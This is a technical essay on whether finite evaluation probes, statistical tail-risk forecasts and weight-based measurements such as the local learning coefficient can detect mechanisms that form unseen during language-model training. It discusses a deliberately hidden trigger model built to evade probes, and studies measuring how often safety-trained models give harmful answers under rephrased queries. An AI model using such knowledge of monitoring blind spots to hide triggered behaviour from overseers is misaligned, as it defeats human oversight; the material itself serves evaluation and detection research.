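These are worst-case results from a single-author preprint. Srivastava designed the unsafe model to be as hard to catch as possible, and notes that the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like it. The preprint is rough in places. Partway through the proof of a separate theorem, about testers who can look inside the model, Srivastava finds that a constant is too small and replaces it. But the passive bound uses a standard argument that a reader can check by hand.

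The argument also applies to pretraining. Suppose two runs produce models that give the same answers except on the triggers, to which only one model has learned a response. If no probe is a trigger, the two runs produce the same record of probe answers. In a real network the weights would differ, so the answers to the probes would probably differ slightly too. The proof also does not use how a network's structure ties together its answers on different inputs, which theorems about identifying a network from finitely many inputs rely on.

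### How much text is of a kind not yet seen?

The rule of three applies to one region at a time. A team may also want to know what share of the training mix consists of kinds of text that its sample missed. Alan Turing's estimate of this share, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of categories that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the sample size.

This works because each probe can be treated as a new draw and compared with the rest of the sample. Its category is new if no other probe shares it, so the fraction of probes that are alone in their category is a good estimate of the chance that the next random probe will fall in a new category.

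Suppose the team sorts its 2,000 passages into kinds and finds 180 kinds that contain only one passage each. The Good–Turing estimate is 180/2,000, so about 9% of the training mix belongs to kinds that the sample missed. If the kinds correspond to mechanisms, coverage is about 91%. The team still wouldn't know what the missing kinds are, or whether there are fifty of them or five million.

Like claim (b), the estimate requires probes drawn at random from the distribution of interest. It also requires a way to sort them into categories, which is harder. Sorting by topic is easy, but two passages about chess may depend on different mechanisms, and a passage about chess and one about cookery may depend on the same one. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts. If every passage is its own category, the estimate is that the sample has missed everything, and if they all belong to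 the single category "text", it is that the sample has missed nothing. Even a perfect sorting by the mechanisms a model uses now could group together inputs that a mechanism formed later will process differently.

### A long tail of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made an early attempt to sort text by mechanism, as part of a theory about how common the mechanisms are. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models get larger, although particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They proposed that knowledge comes in discrete skills, or quanta, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most useful skills first. They also assumed that the frequency of the skills follows a power law, so that the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to

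k^−(α+1)

If the model has learned the n most common skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^−α. As n grows, many sudden drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size with the same exponent α, so researchers can estimate α by comparing models of different sizes.

The theory worked on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required a small network to predict from 100 random bits whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

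For real text, Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of 0.083 from six Pythia models, which implies that skill frequencies fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and clustered them by gradient, grouping tokens together if lowering the loss on each would push the weights in similar directions. Many of the clusters made sense. One consisted of places where the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The cluster sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but is a weak test of it.

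If the formula is right and each prediction depends on one skill, we can calculate the share of predictions in the training mix that depend on a skill missing from a random sample of tokens. The table shows this share for both slopes.

| Random tokens in the sample | Missed, slope −1.08 | Missed, slope −1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 32% | 5% |
| 100 million | 27% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 23% | 2% |

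Halving the missed share takes about 8,500 times as many tokens with the shallower slope and 36 times as many with the steeper one. The difference between the columns is within the measurement's margin of error, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for a real model. But with either slope, a sample of any size will miss some skills because they are too rare.

Many of these skills are too rare for the model to learn, so they cannot cause a transition. The ones that matter for monitoring are common enough for the model to learn but too rare for the probes to catch. If a skill takes 1,000 uses to learn, a model trained on a trillion tokens can learn skills that it needs once in a billion tokens. Because a probe set is much smaller than the training data, it misses many of these skills. A set of 10 million random tokens has a 1% chance of including a use of a skill needed once in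 a billion tokens, and it reliably includes only skills needed at least once in about 3 million. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which derives a scaling law from the same theory, notes that training on the same text again does not add rarer skills to the corpus.

Later work supports parts of the theory. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks that also involved odd and even sums. The individual losses dropped sharply at different times, and the fall in their weighted average was 22.6 times as wide as the fall for a typical task. The network tended to learn common tasks earlier (the rank correlation was −0.80). Minniti and colleagues argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the model already knows, divided by its frequency, so a rare skill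 can come early if it is a small step from skills the model already has. When they made composite tasks five times as common as the simpler tasks underlying them, the network learned most of the composite tasks first. They have not tested the theory on natural language or on large models.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the 2023 model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The assumption that everything a model learns is discrete is also doubtful. Michaud and colleagues say it is probably their riskiest assumption, and in their data the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one. If most rare skills develop gradually, the tail contains fewer transitions than the theory implies, but random probes would still miss whatever the model learns there.

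### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

Researchers can sometimes estimate how a model will behave on inputs rarer than any in their sample, provided each input gives a graded measurement rather than a yes or no. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 would almost certainly look harmless in an ordinary test.

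The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows in a regular way with the number of queries. If p is the highest probability expected among n queries, −ln p shrinks as a power of n. For example, if p is 0.0001 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 1,000, −ln p has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, p will be 0.1 for 10,000 queries and about 0.32 for 100,000. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest values in their sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They expect the pattern because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample.

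They tested the method on queries seeking harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. The models were two versions of Claude and their base models. Most tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling many responses. They then used small subsets of the queries to predict the worst query's probability in much larger subsets. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method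 that uses the top ten.

By the rule of three, a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sampled responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number with importance sampling. The method samples responses from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations. It then weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so a response that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts for a thousandth. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

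One study tested five open models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, using 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 responses per question, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. When another model rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to about one in five. This makes it harder to rely on sorting probes into categories, because a model can respond very differently to two inputs that a person would call the same.

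Angell and colleagues then pooled 7,725 rephrased questions, 25 versions of each of 309 originals, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. Estimates from the evaluation set accurately predicted how likely the deployment set was to include a question with a probability of harm above a given level. But because the split was random, almost every original question had versions in both sets. The deployment questions were new in wording but not in subject, so this was a fairly easy test.

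Both methods assume that deployment inputs resemble evaluation inputs. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries. Neither study followed a model through pretraining. A team could apply these methods to each checkpoint, but only where ordinary inputs give some sign of the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour depends on an exact trigger, and every other query has a practically zero probability of eliciting it, there is no trend to extrapolate.

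### Choosing the probes by hand

A team that knows which region to test may need far fewer probes. Random sampling needs about 100 million excerpts to collect 100 from a region with a share ε of one in a million, but the team may be able to collect or write 100 examples directly, whatever the value of ε. If ordinary changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the average over those 100 examples has a standard error of 0.01 nats, so a fall of only 0.05 nats would be clearly visible.

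Stratified sampling does this systematically. The team divides the text into categories, samples each separately, and reports a result for each. It can still estimate the average over the whole training mix by weighting each category by its share. Using 100 probes in each of 10,000 categories would take a million probes. Random sampling from the whole mix would take three times as many to have a 95% chance of including even one excerpt from a region that makes up a millionth of the mix. If chess were its own category, the team would see the one-nat fall that was hidden in the average of its 2,000 passages.

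Hand-chosen probes also have gaps. A "chess" category may not include the kind of endgame that a new mechanism handles, and short passages on every topic don't cover long contexts. Searching for prompts that trigger a behaviour can find cases nobody thought to list, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss behaviours if it covers the wrong prompts, and can also find ones too rare to matter.

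The miss formula does not apply to a category that nobody listed, because the team did not choose its probes at random. The chance of missing such a category may be 100%, and adding probes to the listed categories won't lower it. The team can estimate how much text the list leaves out by drawing random passages and counting those that fit no category. If all 3,000 passages in a sample fit a listed category, the team can be 95% confident that unlisted text makes up less than about 0.1% of the training mix, which could still be a billion tokens in a trillion-token run.

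## Could finitely many inputs determine the whole network?

Srivastava's two models agree on every probe and differ only on the triggers. Such a pair is easy to write down as two tables of answers, but a neural network computes all its answers from one set of weights, so changing the weights to alter one answer usually alters others too. If the answers depend on each other tightly enough, observing no change on the right finite set of inputs could establish claim (c), that nothing changed on any input.

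Finitely many inputs are enough to determine a polynomial if its degree is known. Two parabolas that agree at three points agree everywhere, because their difference has degree at most two, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most two has at most two zeros. In the same way, n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most n.

### A theorem for smooth networks

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved a similar result for neural networks that are analytic in both their inputs and their weights, which means that near any point a convergent power series gives the network's exact output. Whether a network qualifies depends mostly on its activation function, the fixed curve that it applies to each neuron's total input. Tanh, the sigmoid, sine and SiLU (a smooth activation common in language models) are analytic. The softmax that turns attention scores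 into attention weights is also analytic, so transformers with analytic activations qualify.

Let q be the number of weights, and let f(p, θ) be the network's output on input p when its weights are θ. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, and for all weight settings θ₁ and θ₂,

f(pⱼ, θ₁) = f(pⱼ, θ₂) for every probe pⱼ, if and only if f(p, θ₁) = f(p, θ₂) for every input p

"Almost any" means the bad choices of probes have zero total volume, so a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of being bad. A single good set of probes works for every pair of weight settings.

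A model with 7 billion parameters would need 14,000,000,001 probes, which is a lot but within reach. If each position in a text counted as a separate input, 14 billion tokens would be enough for one checkpoint. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because prefixes of the same text are not arbitrarily chosen inputs. The team with 100 checkpoints would need 1.4 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the training run itself.

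Sarangi and colleagues also prove that, if the inputs and weights stay within a bounded region, a second network given only the answers to these 2q + 1 probes can approximate any continuous property of the first network as closely as one likes. The property could be how well a model inflects Georgian verbs, even if no probe contains Georgian. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not how large it has to be or how to train it.

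### Where 2q + 1 comes from

The proof uses the Finite Witness Theorem, proved in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023). Let G(y, w) be an analytic function, where y is a list of numbers of length a. For almost any choice of a + 1 values of w, called witnesses, any y that makes G zero at all the witnesses makes G zero at every w. Sarangi and colleagues let y be a pair of weight settings, which is 2q numbers, let w be a probe, and let G be the squared distance between the two networks' outputs. G is then zero at every w exactly when the two networks compute the same function, and the number of witnesses is 2q + 1.

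A family with only one weight illustrates the count. Suppose the network computes sin(θx), where θ is between 0 and 10. In the plane of pairs (θ₁, θ₂), the pairs that agree at the probe x = 1 form lines. Adding a probe at x = 0.8 leaves only the diagonal, where θ₁ = θ₂, and the points where lines from the two probes cross. One crossing is the pair 2.75 and 9.03. Both weights give about 0.38 at x = 1 and about 0.81 at x = 0.8, but at x = 0.5 one gives 0.98 and the other −0.98. There are only a few crossings, and almost any third probe distinguishes the two weights at every one.

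Each probe therefore removes one dimension, reducing a plane to lines, then points, then nothing. Pairs of networks with q weights each fill a space of 2q dimensions, so 2q probes reduce the undistinguished pairs to isolated points and one more removes those. Amir and colleagues trace this counting argument to a proof about recovering a signal from magnitude-only measurements. Polynomials need only about half as many points because the difference between two polynomials is another polynomial with the same number of coefficients, whereas the difference between two networks generally depends on both sets of weights.

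In general, the number of probes can't be much lower. Sarangi and colleagues study sine networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of m neurons, which have q = 3m + 1 weights. They construct a set of 2q − 2 probes on which two different networks agree, and show that the same happens for every probe set close enough to it. With 100 neurons there are 301 weights, so almost any 603 probes are enough, but some sets of 600 fail, and a random draw of 600 has some chance of producing one of them. This is a worst case, and Sarangi and colleagues don't claim that every activation function needs as many. A real language model may need fewer than 14 billion probes, because each answer contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while the sine network returns a single number.

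### Reading the hidden layers

A developer can also record what happens inside the network, which reduces the number of probes needed. Suppose a layer receives d numbers. Each neuron in it multiplies them by d weights, adds a constant, and applies the activation function. If the developer knows the neuron's inputs and output and can undo the activation function, each probe gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. So d + 1 probes determine the neuron, provided the equations are independent, and the same probes can be used for every neuron in every layer.

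For fully connected networks, the number of probes needed therefore drops to one more than the largest width. A network whose widest layer has 4,096 neurons needs 4,097 probes, however many layers it has. One fewer probe is not enough in general. Given m probes, almost every tanh network with one hidden layer of m neurons has a different network arbitrarily close to it that produces the same activations on all of the probes.

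This result applies more narrowly than the 2q + 1 theorem. It covers almost all weight settings rather than all of them, and it needs an activation function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but sine doesn't, and neither does SiLU, which dips below zero before it rises. A developer could probably get around the activation requirement by recording each neuron's total input before the activation.

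Sarangi and colleagues also prove a bound of q + q_max + 1 probes for any network made of analytic layers, where q is the total number of weights and q_max is the number in the largest layer. Once two networks agree on everything up to some layer, the proof needs only one copy of the earlier weights and two copies of the current layer's. For a model with 7 billion weights in 32 equal layers, the bound is about 7.2 billion probes, roughly half the earlier one.

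Attention has its own structure, which allows a much smaller count. With a single attention head, an input of one token leaves the head nothing to choose between, so the output depends only on the matrix that transforms the token's content. A separate one-token input for each of the d dimensions reveals that matrix. One input of d + 1 tokens then reveals the attention weights, and the logarithms of their ratios give the matrix that produces the attention scores. For a stack of attention layers with at most h heads each, the bound is

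d(2h + 1) + 1

probes, again for almost all weight settings. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, this is 266,241 probes, none longer than 129 tokens. They would determine what the stack does at every length, because two attention layers that agree on all three-token inputs agree on inputs of any length.

If this held for real transformers, a team could check long contexts with short probes. But the proof omits the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights, as well as normalisation and the residual connections that add each layer's input to its output. It also omits position information and the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Position information alone would break the argument for some models, although Sarangi and colleagues don't discuss this. For example, if a model learns a separate vector for each position, a 129-token probe never uses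 the vector for position 5,000.

Sarangi and colleagues tested reconstruction on very small networks by training a copy to match a frozen original on the probes. For a two-layer attention stack with four dimensions and two heads, the copy became essentially exact with nine probes when it could use the hidden activations, compared with the bound of 21. With final outputs alone it took about 31, compared with 193 in the general theorem. So fewer probes than the bounds specify can be enough. With a tanh network of 33 weights, however, the copy trained on final outputs kept a much larger error even as the number of probes grew. Even if only one function fits the probe outputs, training doesn't necessarily find it. The researchers name language models as a direction for future work.

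### A bump between the probes

The theorem fails for ReLU, a very common activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Sarangi and colleagues show that no finite set of probes can identify every ReLU network, and the proof takes only three neurons. For a centre c and a half-width r, they define

g(x) = ReLU(x − c + r) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − r)

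This function is zero except for a triangular bump between c − r and c + r. If the probes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a bump with c = 0.55 and r = 0.04 lies between the probes 0.5 and 0.6.

| x | ReLU(x − 0.51) | −2 ReLU(x − 0.55) | ReLU(x − 0.59) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (probe) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
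| 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.59 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 (probe) | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first neuron starts a rising line, the second bends it downwards, and the third flattens it at zero, where it stays. A network with a narrower bump at the same centre gives the same outputs on every probe, and so does a network that returns zero everywhere. Multiplying the three output weights by 25 makes the bump one unit high, and a larger factor can make it arbitrarily high. Adding probes shrinks the gaps, but a narrow enough bump still fits between any two probes.

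Other work on ReLU networks gets positive results by proving weaker claims or making stronger assumptions. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier research mostly assumed the network's outputs were known throughout a bounded region, not just at finitely many points. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a test of whether a finite sample determines a network's weights among nearby settings. This is closer to monitoring, since neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, but it doesn't exclude a network that has a bump and more distant weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) still lists identification from finite data as a question to investigate.

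A language model with a smooth activation function avoids the ReLU counterexample, but not every current design does. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks changes abruptly, so these models are not analytic even when their activation functions are.

### From a unique function to a certificate

Even for a fully analytic model, the theorem would not give the team a usable certificate. Sarangi and colleagues do not claim that it would, and most of the obstacles below are inferences from the mathematics, not results in their paper.

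The theorem assumes exact outputs, but a computer rounds them. Softplus, given by ln(1 + e^(kx))/k, is a smooth, analytic version of ReLU that differs from it by at most 0.69/k. With k at one million, the two functions are never more than a millionth apart, and in practice almost no test could distinguish a network that uses one from a network that uses the other. The theorem holds for the softplus network but fails for the ReLU network, so the difference must lie in digits too small to measure.

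The bump shows where those digits are. Let S be the sigmoid, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and define

B(x) = S(1000(x − 0.53)) − S(1000(x − 0.57))

This bump is close to 1 at x = 0.55 and falls steeply at both edges. It never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic it changes the output at every probe. But 0.017 outside an edge, it is about e^(−17), or 4 × 10⁻⁸. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 4 × 10⁻⁸ to an output between 1 and 2 leaves it unchanged. The probes at 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.03 from the edges, where the bump is about 10⁻¹³. Models often run at 16-bit precision, which is even coarser.

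On 600 graphs, Amir and colleagues tested whether small networks with analytic activations could tell apart the nodes that a standard algorithm distinguishes. The networks always succeeded, as the theory predicts, but the separation was sometimes weak. The typical distance between two nodes' values was about 0.1, while the smallest was about 10⁻⁷. Amir and colleagues have no bound on how many bits of precision their method needs.

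In principle, a strict enough threshold on the probes could rule out a change of a given size anywhere. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for bounded weights and inputs, the function depends continuously on the answers to the probes, so such a change must move those answers by at least some minimum amount. They don't say how large that minimum is. If the family of networks includes the bump above and the only probes are 0.5 and 0.6, the minimum is no more than about 10⁻¹³, far below the normal movement between checkpoints. Sarangi and colleagues also state that, for their method of reconstructing attention layers, an imperfect fit gives no bound on the error elsewhere.

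The theorem also gives no guarantee for probe sets made of text. "Almost any" refers to inputs that vary continuously, but a language model turns each token into one vector from a fixed list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, each an isolated point in a continuous space. These points have no volume, so every probe set made of text could be among the exceptions without contradicting the theorem.

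The full version of the Finite Witness Theorem does allow witnesses from other sets if, for any two networks that differ, the witnesses that fail to show the difference form a set of lower dimension than the set of all witnesses. Texts are isolated points, so the set of all texts has dimension zero, and only the empty set has a lower dimension. Every text would therefore have to reveal every difference between any two networks. Real models don't meet this condition, since two of them can give the same answer to one text and different answers to another.

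The team could avoid this problem by bypassing the token list and feeding random vectors directly into the first layer. The theorem then applies to inputs of one fixed length at a time, and the team would compare the token lists separately. If two checkpoints gave exactly the same outputs on enough such vectors, they would give the same outputs on all text of that length.

But two checkpoints never agree exactly, so the theorem's condition fails at the first probe, which shows only that the functions differ. A single probe is enough to show that. A collection of 100 checkpoints has dimension zero, so by the Finite Witness Theorem almost any single vector input would, in exact arithmetic, give a different output for each checkpoint that computes a different function. These outputs contain no usable information about which texts the change affects, or how much. A certificate needs a bound on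 how much any input of interest can change when no probe changes by more than a given amount, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

### An approximate version

Sarangi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for ReLU networks, which gives up certainty and tolerates some disagreement. Guarantees of this kind resemble what learning theorists call probably approximately correct, or PAC. The researchers fix one network as the target and draw N probes at random from some distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the family that matches the target exactly on all the probes differs from it on at most a share ε of inputs from that distribution, provided N is at least

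(6/ε) × [qL ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)]

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of hidden neurons and e is about 2.718. A ReLU network with 32 layers of about 15,000 neurons has roughly 7 billion weights. To guarantee agreement on 99% of inputs with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 3,500 trillion probes. Reading the hidden layers removes the factor L outside the logarithm and brings the number down to about 92 trillion.

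The rule of three needs only about 300 probes for the same 1%. The PAC bound requires far more because it covers every network in the family at once, including one that somebody builds after seeing the probes, with bumps placed between them. In an ordinary training run, if the team keeps the probes out of the training data and never uses the results to steer training, the checkpoints don't depend on the probes, and the rule of three applies to any two of them. The PAC bound matters mainly where someone might fit a model to a known test.

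In either case, matching has to allow for the small movements between checkpoints, and the guarantee covers only a share of inputs. Sarangi and colleagues also express the guarantee as an overall error. If no output is larger than B in size, two networks that disagree on at most a share ε of inputs have a root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared difference over the distribution) of at most 2B√ε.

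A small overall error can still hide a large local one. If two networks are identical except on a region with a share of 10⁻⁶, where their outputs differ by 1, the root-mean-square difference is

√(10⁻⁶ × 1²) = 0.001

A root-mean-square difference of 0.001 could come from a difference of 1 on a 10⁻⁶ share of the training mix, or a difference of 10 on a 10⁻⁸ share. In a mix of a trillion tokens, a share of 10⁻⁶ is a million tokens. The team would need an overall bound of about 0.00003 to exclude a difference of 1 on a region a thousand times smaller. Because the bound falls only with the inverse square root of the number of probes, tightening it from 0.001 to 0.00003 takes about a thousand times as many probes.

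## Can measurements of the weights replace probes?

A probe shows a change only if it triggers the mechanism that changed. The weights contain every mechanism the model has, including those that no probe triggers, and the team already has 100 saved checkpoints. Comparing the weights across checkpoints might therefore reveal changes that the probes miss.

Some measurements of the weights need no text, such as how large the weights are, how the strength of each weight matrix is spread across different directions, and how far the weights moved between two checkpoints. These measurements can't leave out a topic, but they don't show how a change in the weights affects the model's behavior. Others, such as curvature, the LLC and features learned from activations, describe how the weights affect the loss or the activations, so the team has to run the model on some text to get them. They are easier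 to interpret, but they can miss changes that affect only topics the text doesn't cover.

### Measurements that need no text

The simplest measurement of the weights is the norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that between two checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights, ordinary training moves every weight up or down at random by about 0.0001. The norm of the difference is 0.0001 × √(7 billion), or about 8.37. If the model also forms a new mechanism by changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each, that part has a norm of 1, and the total is √(8.37² + 1²), or 8.43. This rise of 0.7% would be easy to miss, just as a change on a few inputs is easy to miss in an average loss. If all 10,000 weights are in one of 32 equal layers, that layer's norm rises by about 21%, so it helps to measure each layer separately.

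The singular values of the difference can show more than its norm. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The singular value of a piece is its strength, and the spectrum is the list of all the singular values. Suppose each weight in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns moves up or down by 0.0001 at random. The norm of the difference is 0.41, but it is spread over thousands of pieces, so the largest singular value is only about 0.013. A new mechanism that adds one piece of strength 0.05 raises the norm by only 0.7%, but that piece is about four times as strong as any of the random ones. A piece with a strength below about 0.006 would not stand out from them. New mechanisms are harder to identify in real training, because the model is also adjusting many common mechanisms, each of which can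 have a large singular value.

Neither number measures how a change in the weights affects the model's outputs. If two neurons in a layer swapped places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the checkpoints before and after the swap would look far apart but compute the same function. Identical weights would establish claim (c), that nothing changed on any input, but every training step changes the weights. A small difference in the weights limits how much any output can change, but this limit becomes very loose in deep networks. If each layer can double a disturbance in the worst case, 32 layers can multiply it by about 4 billion.

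### What the local learning coefficient measures

The LLC measures how much freedom there is to change the weights near a checkpoint without raising the loss. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the checkpoint's occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the LLC.

With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is ½. If the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, λ is ¾. So a weight that affects the loss quadratically adds ½, a weight with a flatter effect adds less, and an unused weight adds nothing. Making a term steeper by scaling it doesn't change λ, so 100w₁² has the same λ as w₁². The LLC is therefore something like a count of the parameters in use, and a lower value means a simpler model.

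Nobody can calculate that volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used this estimator:

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of nearby sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. At each step it draws a batch of text, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, pulls them back slightly towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise. Over many steps, it visits each weight setting with a probability proportional to

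exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the checkpoint)

nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 21.7, which makes weights with a loss 0.1 nats higher about a ninth as likely to be sampled as other weights at the same distance from the checkpoint. If the sampled weights have an average loss 1 nat above the checkpoint's, the estimated LLC is 21.7.

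Strictly, the definition applies only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. The researchers still got stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They had to tune the sampler's settings, and they warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

### Five stages in a small language model

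Hoogland and colleagues trained a model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile for 50,000 steps. They estimated the LLC throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. They looked for changes in the model that might explain the stages only after marking them.

| Steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
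| 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It starts using the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at learning from earlier text |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

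The advantage over a probe for induction heads is that the researchers didn't have to know what they were looking for. Runs with other random seeds produced similar stages. However, the stages and the changes roughly coincide in time, and the researchers do not claim to have shown a causal link. They also found that in the 900–6,500 stage, the heads that later made up the induction circuit had begun to connect to each other before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

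The final stage takes up two thirds of the run. The LLC curve shows it as a separate stage, but the researchers couldn't find out what was happening in it. They say there may be other developments that their tests didn't capture or that were too small to show up in the LLC.

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the LLC comes from, gives a reason to expect the LLC to change during a transition. The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs up whole regions of weight settings. After n data points, it favours the region with the lowest value of

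n × loss + LLC × ln n

Suppose one region has a loss of 2.0 and an LLC of 100, and another has a loss of 1.9 and an LLC of 300. The learner favours the simpler region with 10,000 data points and the more accurate one with 30,000. The switch comes at about 20,000 data points, where the LLC jumps from 100 to 300. Real training does not work like this, and the researchers treat the theory as an analogy. The example also doesn't explain why the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

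A second experiment in the same paper is more encouraging for a team worried about inputs it didn't probe. The researchers trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to fit a linear relationship from examples in its input. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated LLC fell markedly over the same period, even though the researchers calculated it using typical inputs. Many weights in the final normalisation layer also went to zero, which is visible without running the model. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. If so, the change showed up in the LLC because it affected weights that typical inputs also use. Curvature-based statistics did not show clear stage boundaries in this model.

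### A structure that the stages had not revealed

The LLC is a single number for the whole model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) broke the measurement down by attention head and by token for the same 3-million-parameter model. They used the same kind of sampler to disturb the weights of one head at a time, and measured whether the loss on each token tended to rise and fall with the overall loss. The model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 numbers. Tokens that depend on the heads in similar ways get similar numbers.

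They did this for 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, patents, legal opinions and Wikipedia. They then mapped the tokens with UMAP, which places points with similar numbers close together. On the maps, tokens that continue a repeated pattern separated from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed.

The maps also showed a group of tokens that nobody had noticed in this model, made up of spaces that follow a long run of other spaces. The researchers call it the spacing fin. Tokens further out in the fin have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Wang and colleagues can't fully explain how the counting works. The fin had detached from the main body of the map by step 9,000 and reattached at one end by step 17,500. The other end attached sometime during the last stage,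 in which Hoogland and colleagues had found nothing. All four random seeds that Wang and colleagues tested produced a fin, although in two of them it never detached.

A simpler analysis would have missed the fin. The three directions that explain the most variation in the 16 numbers account for about 98.4% of it, but the fin is not visible in them. The finding also depended on the text, since runs of spaces are common in code and one of the 13 parts was code from GitHub.

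### What the LLC misses

Take the earlier example of a mechanism worth 2 nats on one passage in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats on average. Wang and colleagues used an nβ of 30, so a broken mechanism shifts the exponent in the sampler's formula by

30 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00006

The sampler is therefore almost as likely to visit weights with the mechanism broken as weights with it intact (the ratio is about 0.99994). Even if the sampler broke the mechanism at every step, the estimated LLC would rise by only 0.00006.

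In theory the LLC should count this mechanism in full, because steepness doesn't affect λ. The problem is the estimator, which works at a fixed nβ and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. For one weight with a loss of a × w², it gives

nβ × a / (2 × nβ × a + γ)

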